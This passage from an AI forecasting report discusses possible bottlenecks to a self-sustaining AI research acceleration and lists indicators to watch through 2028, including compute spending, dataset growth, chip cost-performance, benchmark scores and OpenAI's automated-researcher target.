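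There are limits besides computing. Trammell's July report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that millions of AI researchers would struggle to divide their work and recombine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it. In a July note on the economics of such feedback, METR (2026) found none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

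The limits are probably weaker for coding than for most fields, because tests give quick feedback. A forecast to 2031 should therefore include the speed-up already under way. It should treat a self-sustaining acceleration as a separate possibility, because the available data are too limited to estimate its probability reliably.

### What to check by the end of 2028

| Date | Observation | How to read it |
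|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2027 | Anthropic's annualised spending on computing | About $40 billion means constant spending; about $140 billion means 3.5-fold growth |
| August 2027 | Size of The Stack's full dataset, if Hugging Face repeats the crawl with the same rules | 164 TB means 20% growth a year; 192 TB means 30% |
| End of 2027 | Average chip performance per dollar, compared with the end of 2025 | 2.2 times means 49% a year; 1.8 times means the older rate of 33% |
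| End of 2027 | Best score on Epoch AI's index, from 166 in September 2026 | About 184 fits the present pace; about 178 fits constant spending |
| January 2028 | Computing power of Meta's Hyperion | Much less than 3.7 million H100-equivalents means construction or supply is holding developers back |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher | A success matters for the forecast if algorithms then improve faster without more computing |

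Some of these indicators need careful interpretation. Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it can grow even if training runs don't. The index covers more than code. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra led overall in September but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI says it has already met its goal of an automated research intern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Because companies set and judge such goals themselves, meeting one is weaker evidence than a measured fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score.

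The middle case and the third are identical until December 2028, so spending figures for 2027 cannot distinguish them. Forecasters can instead tell them apart by the large sites that developers have started and financed by the end of 2028, because those sites will largely determine how much computing developers can use in 2030.
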